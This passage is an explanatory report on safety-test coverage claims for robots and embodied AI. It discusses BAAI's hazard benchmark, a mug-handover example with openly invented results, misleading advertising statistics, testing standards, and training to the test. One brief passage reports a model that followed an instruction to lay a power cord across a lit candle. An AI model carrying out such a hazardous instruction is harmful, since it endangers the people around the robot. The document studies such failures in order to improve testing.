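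Even within one benchmark, the count depends on the unit. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models for robots recognise physical hazards and respond safely. It has 1,632 samples but only 844 visual scenarios, or about two samples per scenario. The paper reports both numbers. Reporting only the number of samples would make the benchmark seem almost twice as varied as it is.

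### Over 20,000 test cases in Beijing

On 24 November 2026, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched a system for evaluating robots and the models that control them. In *Focus on Application Safety* (2026), the academy's head, Wang Zhongyuan, told CCTV News that it had generated over 20,000 test cases, which he called the industry's largest dataset for what the academy terms "human-sense safety".

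According to Eastmoney's *BAAI Launches the REAL Platform* (2026), the Embodied-SafeWorld benchmark has exactly 21,600 cases. It includes nine types of risk and six evaluation dimensions.

The institute sensibly uses the benchmark to judge whether a robot's behaviour would harm people, since a robot can move correctly and still hurt someone. Li Chaozhuo, who leads the institute's work on trustworthy AI, said in Beijing Business Today's *Physical AI Has a New Exam Room* (2026) that earlier safety work mostly concerned the robot's own movements, such as collisions and unstable grasps. In CCTV's example, models were told to lay a lamp's power cord across a lit candle. One model did nothing, and another placed the cord exactly as instructed and scored zero.

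CCTV also describes the procedure. A large model writes the cases, the model under test reasons about each one and generates a video of its actions, and people and models score the result. Knowing this makes the 20,000 cases much easier to interpret. They test judgement about dangerous actions and could show whether a model would hand a scalding mug to a toddler, but a generated video is poor evidence of whether a real gripper would hold an oily mug.

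The launch reports do not give the number of cases for each risk. If the cases were split evenly, each of the nine risks would have 2,400. If the six evaluation dimensions also divide the cases, each combination of risk and dimension would have 400, but the dimensions may instead be criteria for scoring every answer. A buyer should check whether the white paper gives these details before drawing conclusions from the total.

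How to interpret a score also depends on which models were tested and how the test cases were chosen. NetEase's *BAAI Launches an Open Innovation Platform for Physical AI* (2026) lists four classes of tested model, including general language models and vision-language-action models. These classes normally produce different outputs, so a tester would need to explain how each one answered the same case. Eastmoney reports that the institute used a "self-evolving" red team, meaning one that adapts its tests. If the red team favoured cases that models had failed, the failure rate would not estimate how often a robot causes harm in use.

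The wider system also includes tests in which robots act. Zhidongxi's *BAAI Launches a Full Evaluation System for Physical AI* (2026) gives these totals for its two manipulation leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Tasks | Episodes | Average per model and task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | 98 | 42,000 | 43 |
| Physical robots | 10 | 50 | 5,000 | 10 |

The last column is simple division. Ten successes in ten episodes are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Running 5,000 episodes is a lot of work for a physical benchmark, but the total gives little information about any one task.

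### What a claim has to include

A tester can make a coverage claim assessable by stating twelve things.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Intended use and exclusions | The reader can't otherwise tell whether an untested condition is a gap |
| Dimensions and how the tester chose them | A tester may have picked them for their risk or because they were easy to vary |
| Levels, with units | "Oily" could mean a friction coefficient of 0.3, at which the gripper holds a full mug, or 0.15, at which it doesn't |
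| Order of combinations covered | Twelve tests can cover every pair of levels but only 6% of the cells |
| Planned and realised coverage | Some planned conditions never occur, often because the robot fails first |
| Episodes per cell, including the smallest number | An average of ten can hide cells with one |
| Simulated or physical | A simulated gripper may hold objects unrealistically firmly |
| Sampling method and weights | The reader needs both to estimate the failure rate in use |
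| Results by cell, with intervals | A good average can hide a dangerous cell, and five clean episodes in a cell prove little |
| Severe failures, one by one | A single scald disappears in a percentage |
| Policy version and test dates | Retraining the policy or rearranging the room can change the result |
| Known gaps | The tester usually knows about omissions that a reader could not guess |

Zaid Tahir's *Situation hyperspace* (University of York, 2020) suggests giving the public a situation coverage figure along with a self-driving car's pass or fail rate. Giving both is better than giving either alone, but it leaves out which situations the tester counted and where the failures occurred.

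Intended use matters in law as well as in engineering. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, gives the example of a warehouse robot tested mainly in good light among tidy shelves. If the buyer's warehouse has changing light and people walking through, the test does not support the seller's claims, even if every result is correct. The firm advises companies to state known limits in the product manual and sales material, and to check that the version, functions and conditions in a supplier's test report match the product.

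A coverage claim may need to include more than the neural network's version number. Han Kun counts prompts, plug-ins, knowledge bases and control settings as part of the version, because changing any of them can change what the robot does. For example, a new limit on grip force could change the mug robot's behavior as much as retraining.

Units make most levels repeatable, but they don't record where each object stood on the table. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend marking positions in the scene or overlaying a saved image on the live camera view, so the tester can put each object back. The tester can publish the saved images with the results.

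The tester also has to define a severe failure before the first episode. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, has a severity scale that could help. Level S2 is a recoverable problem with the task, without unsafe motion. At S3, the robot makes an unintended movement that stays within a safe range, can be stopped and hurts nobody. S5 means severe injury, death or similarly irreversible harm. The tester could list every failure above S3 individually.

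The report also needs a rule for counting near misses. *LEASH* (2026), a study of safety checks for robots run by AI agents, uses one label for actual harm and for situations that would probably have caused harm without intervention, on the grounds that judging how close each run came to damage is subjective and makes labels inconsistent. Under this rule, an arm about to hit a person counts the same as one that strikes the table. The combined label helps keep counts consistent, but a buyer will want to know which of the two happened, so the individual descriptions are still necessary. For the mug robot, the rule would also count a harmless spill of lukewarm test water on someone's hand, because hot tea would have scalded them.

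### A coverage statement for the mug robot

The following statement uses invented results for the mug test.

> We tested policy 3.2 on one physical robot in a laboratory kitchen, 2–13 November 2026, using lukewarm water. The policy is for handing mugs to adults indoors, excluding boiling liquids. A hazard analysis gave five dimensions: friction (coefficient 0.5, 0.35, 0.15), mass (300, 450, 600 g), reach (1 s early, on cue, 2 s late, or withdrawal from 5 cm at 0.5 m/s), light (500 lux, 50 lux, or over 5% of pixels overexposed) and bystander (absent, or crossing within 1 m). We planned five episodes in each of 216 equally weighted cells. The bystander blocked the glare lamp, so only 180 cells (83%) and 88 of 89 pairs of values occurred, with 5–10 episodes in each of those cells. In two episodes, a dropped mug spilled water on the receiver's hand. Both involved a full, oily mug and a withdrawal.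 We did not test glare with a bystander, the effect of handle direction, or other kitchens. In separate simulations, 53 of 18,920 handovers ended in a drop.

| Mug | Person | Episodes | Drops | Upper 95% bound on drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry or damp | Takes it | 540 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Dry or damp | Withdraws | 180 | 1 | 2.6% |
| Oily | Takes it | 270 | 6 | 4.3% |
| Oily | Withdraws | 90 | 18 | 28% |

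The bounds apply to the test's equal mix of conditions within each group. The table groups cells for brevity, so the tester would attach a file with the results for all 180 cells. The file would show, for example, whether the 18 drops with oily mugs and withdrawals were spread across cells or concentrated among the heaviest mugs.

Some cells have ten episodes because the bystander stood in front of the lamp and blocked it. The camera then recorded an ordinary bright room, so those 180 episodes counted towards the cells for bright light with a bystander. A tester who counted episodes from the plan would have reported 100% coverage.

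An advertiser could describe the same results in one sentence:

> In 20,000 test cases with 99% scenario coverage, our robot avoided dropping the mug 99.6% of the time.

Every number in it is correct.

| Advertisement | Full statement | What the advertisement hides |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 test cases | 1,080 physical and 18,920 simulated episodes | About 95% of the cases involved no physical robot |
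| 99% scenario coverage | 99% of pairs, 83% of cells | The robot never met 36 of the planned combinations |
| No drop in 99.6% of cases | No drop in 97.5% of physical episodes | Simulated handovers outnumber physical ones by more than 17 to 1 |
| One overall rate | Rates for four groups | The robot dropped one in five oily mugs when the person withdrew |
| No mention of injuries | Two spills on a hand | Both would have been dangerous with hot tea |
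| "Our robot" | Policy 3.2, one kitchen, November 2026 | A buyer may receive a different version and use it in a different room |

If the advertiser restored only one of these facts, the rate for oily mugs and withdrawals would probably help a buyer most because, unlike a corrected coverage figure of 83%, it identifies a situation the buyer can try to avoid.

### What standards and regulations require

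Few rules require developers to publish a coverage claim. Several require evidence that testing was broad enough, which a developer may have to show to an assessor or an approval authority. These rules generally don't specify how to measure breadth.

| Document | Status | Evidence of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34502, on scenario-based safety evaluation of automated driving | Published in 2022, voluntary | Calls for a systematic set of safety-relevant scenarios, with no universal percentage |
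| UL 4600, on the safety of autonomous products | Third edition published in 2023, voluntary | Requires an argument that testing is adequate, and leaves the measure to the developer |
| UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | Requires specified track tests and an audit of safety documents, with no coverage percentage |
| Broader UN regulation on automated driving systems | Draft scheduled for a vote in June 2026 | The draft relies on a safety case, tests and audits, with no universal percentage |
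| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 | Requires a risk assessment and technical documentation, with no scenario coverage measure |
| ISO 25785-1, on robots that must balance actively | In development, expected in 2028 | No final requirements yet |

ISO 34502 is the closest standard to the methods used for the mug grid. It organises scenarios by whether a disturbance affects an automated car's perception, comes from the surrounding traffic, or affects control of the vehicle. Two related standards supply vocabulary that a coverage claim needs. ISO 34503 describes how to specify an operational design domain, and ISO 34504 describes how to categorise scenarios, including with tags. A developer who follows all three must still justify how finely to divide a condition such as rain.

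UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for its intended use. Tahir explains that the evidence should combine formal analysis, tests with and without knowledge of the system's internals, closed-course trials and public-road trials. He adds that the standard is not and cannot be fully prescriptive. A coverage percentage can support one step in the argument, but the developer must justify the choice of dimensions.

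The UN rules apply to road vehicles, so they would not cover a kitchen robot. Regulation No. 157 takes a more prescriptive approach by specifying situations for the track tests, such as another vehicle cutting in, which makes different manufacturers' results easier to compare. But a short list of fixed tests cannot represent everything a car will meet, so the regulation also includes an audit of how the manufacturer handled other hazards.

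The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers many kinds of robot, requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The mug robot's manufacturer would have to consider a child reaching for the mug, even if the instructions restrict the robot to adults. If sensor data control the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, the technical file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits and how the manufacturer tested and validated it. A statement with the twelve items would provide much of this information, though the regulation does not prescribe its format.

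ISO 25785-1 concerns a different danger. A humanoid robot that loses power can fall on someone, so an emergency stop may not make it safe. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that the project covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whatever their shape. That would exclude a mug-handing arm bolted to a kitchen counter. The project was approved in May 2025, and its organisers hope to publish the standard in about May 2028. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint in July 2026 also gave mid-2028. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer can't truthfully claim to meet the finished version, and no one can say whether it will require coverage evidence.

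China began developing common test methods sooner. Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026) describes the country's first industry standard for embodied AI, drafted by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and over 40 other organisations. The standard sets out a unified framework for benchmark testing and was due to take effect on 1 June 2026. Common methods help buyers compare robots, but two robots can pass the same benchmark without either having been tested under the buyer's conditions.

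### Training to the published dimensions

A developer who knows that the test uses friction coefficients of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 can train the robot on those three surfaces. The robot's score would then improve more than its ability to handle other mugs. This is a serious objection to publishing dimensions and levels, because developers already train for the kinds of change that benchmarks measure.

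Phoenix Technology's *HiDream Releases an Embodied World Model* (2026) reports that HiDream's model took first place on the robustness leaderboard of RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark, with an average score of 0.692. The tests vary the background, light, materials, camera position, image quality, wording and the robot's starting state. HiDream says it trained the model with changing light, smeared images and blocked views.

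It is legitimate to train a robot on the changes that a benchmark tests. A robot that has learned to cope with poor light is more useful in a home, and a benchmark that encourages such training has done some good. But a high score after this training is weak evidence of how the robot will handle changes outside the training set. Xiao and colleagues' policy, for example, gained far more from training on the tested combination of changes than from training on single changes.

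An evaluator can publish the dimensions and their ranges but keep some test values secret. For friction, the public range might be 0.1 to 0.6, with hidden tests at 0.22 and 0.43. The hidden values should lie inside the public range, because a failure at 0.05 would be outside the conditions the developer claimed.

A lower score at hidden levels does not prove that the developer trained to the test, because those levels may simply be harder. The evaluator can check by running an older policy as well. Suppose the two policies succeed at these rates:

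| Policy | Published levels | Hidden levels |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 78% | 76% |
| New | 95% | 80% |
| Gain | 17 points | 4 points |

The old policy does only slightly worse on the hidden levels, so most of the new policy's gain is specific to the published ones. With 200 episodes in each of the four groups, the difference of 13 points between the gains has a standard error of about 5 points. With 20 episodes in each, the standard error would be about 17 points, too large for the evaluator to conclude much.

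Hidden levels also become less useful with repeated submissions, because a developer who submits 50 versions and keeps the best one can fit the hidden test without seeing it. Evaluators can limit submissions, replace the hidden levels from time to time and publish the old ones so that others can check the results. They could also keep a whole dimension secret, such as the direction of the mug's handle, but should eventually disclose it so that outsiders can judge whether it belonged in the test.

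Keeping the dimensions themselves secret to prevent this kind of training would have serious drawbacks. A buyer could not tell whether the test included wet mugs, and a researcher could not point out that it omitted mirrors.

### The cost of a detailed report

Reporting twelve items and a file of results for every cell takes less work than small laboratories may expect. Most of the items describe decisions the tester has to make before the first episode anyway. Recording the policy version takes seconds, and a program can count episodes per cell from a log. Testers do have to measure friction between episodes, check from the recordings which conditions occurred and agree on what counts as severe.

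A report should also give enough detail to support its claim. A laboratory comparing two training methods on one table can just name the table, the lamp and the number of episodes, as long as it makes no claim about kitchens. A company that sells a robot to carry hot drinks past children should give its customers much more detail.

Companies may have a stronger reason to withhold results, because a full list of failures could reveal trade secrets or help a competitor. An independent auditor could examine the complete records while the company publishes a one-page summary with the coverage figures, the worst cells, the severe failures and the known gaps. The auditor should choose which episodes to check. If 59 randomly chosen records all match their videos, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the records are wrong.

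A 5% error rate would be far too high for severe failures. In a test of 1,080 handovers, it would allow more than 50 wrong records, which could easily include two scalds. The auditor should therefore review every episode in which a force sensor, a wet glove or a complaint suggests that something went wrong, including those the company recorded as successes.
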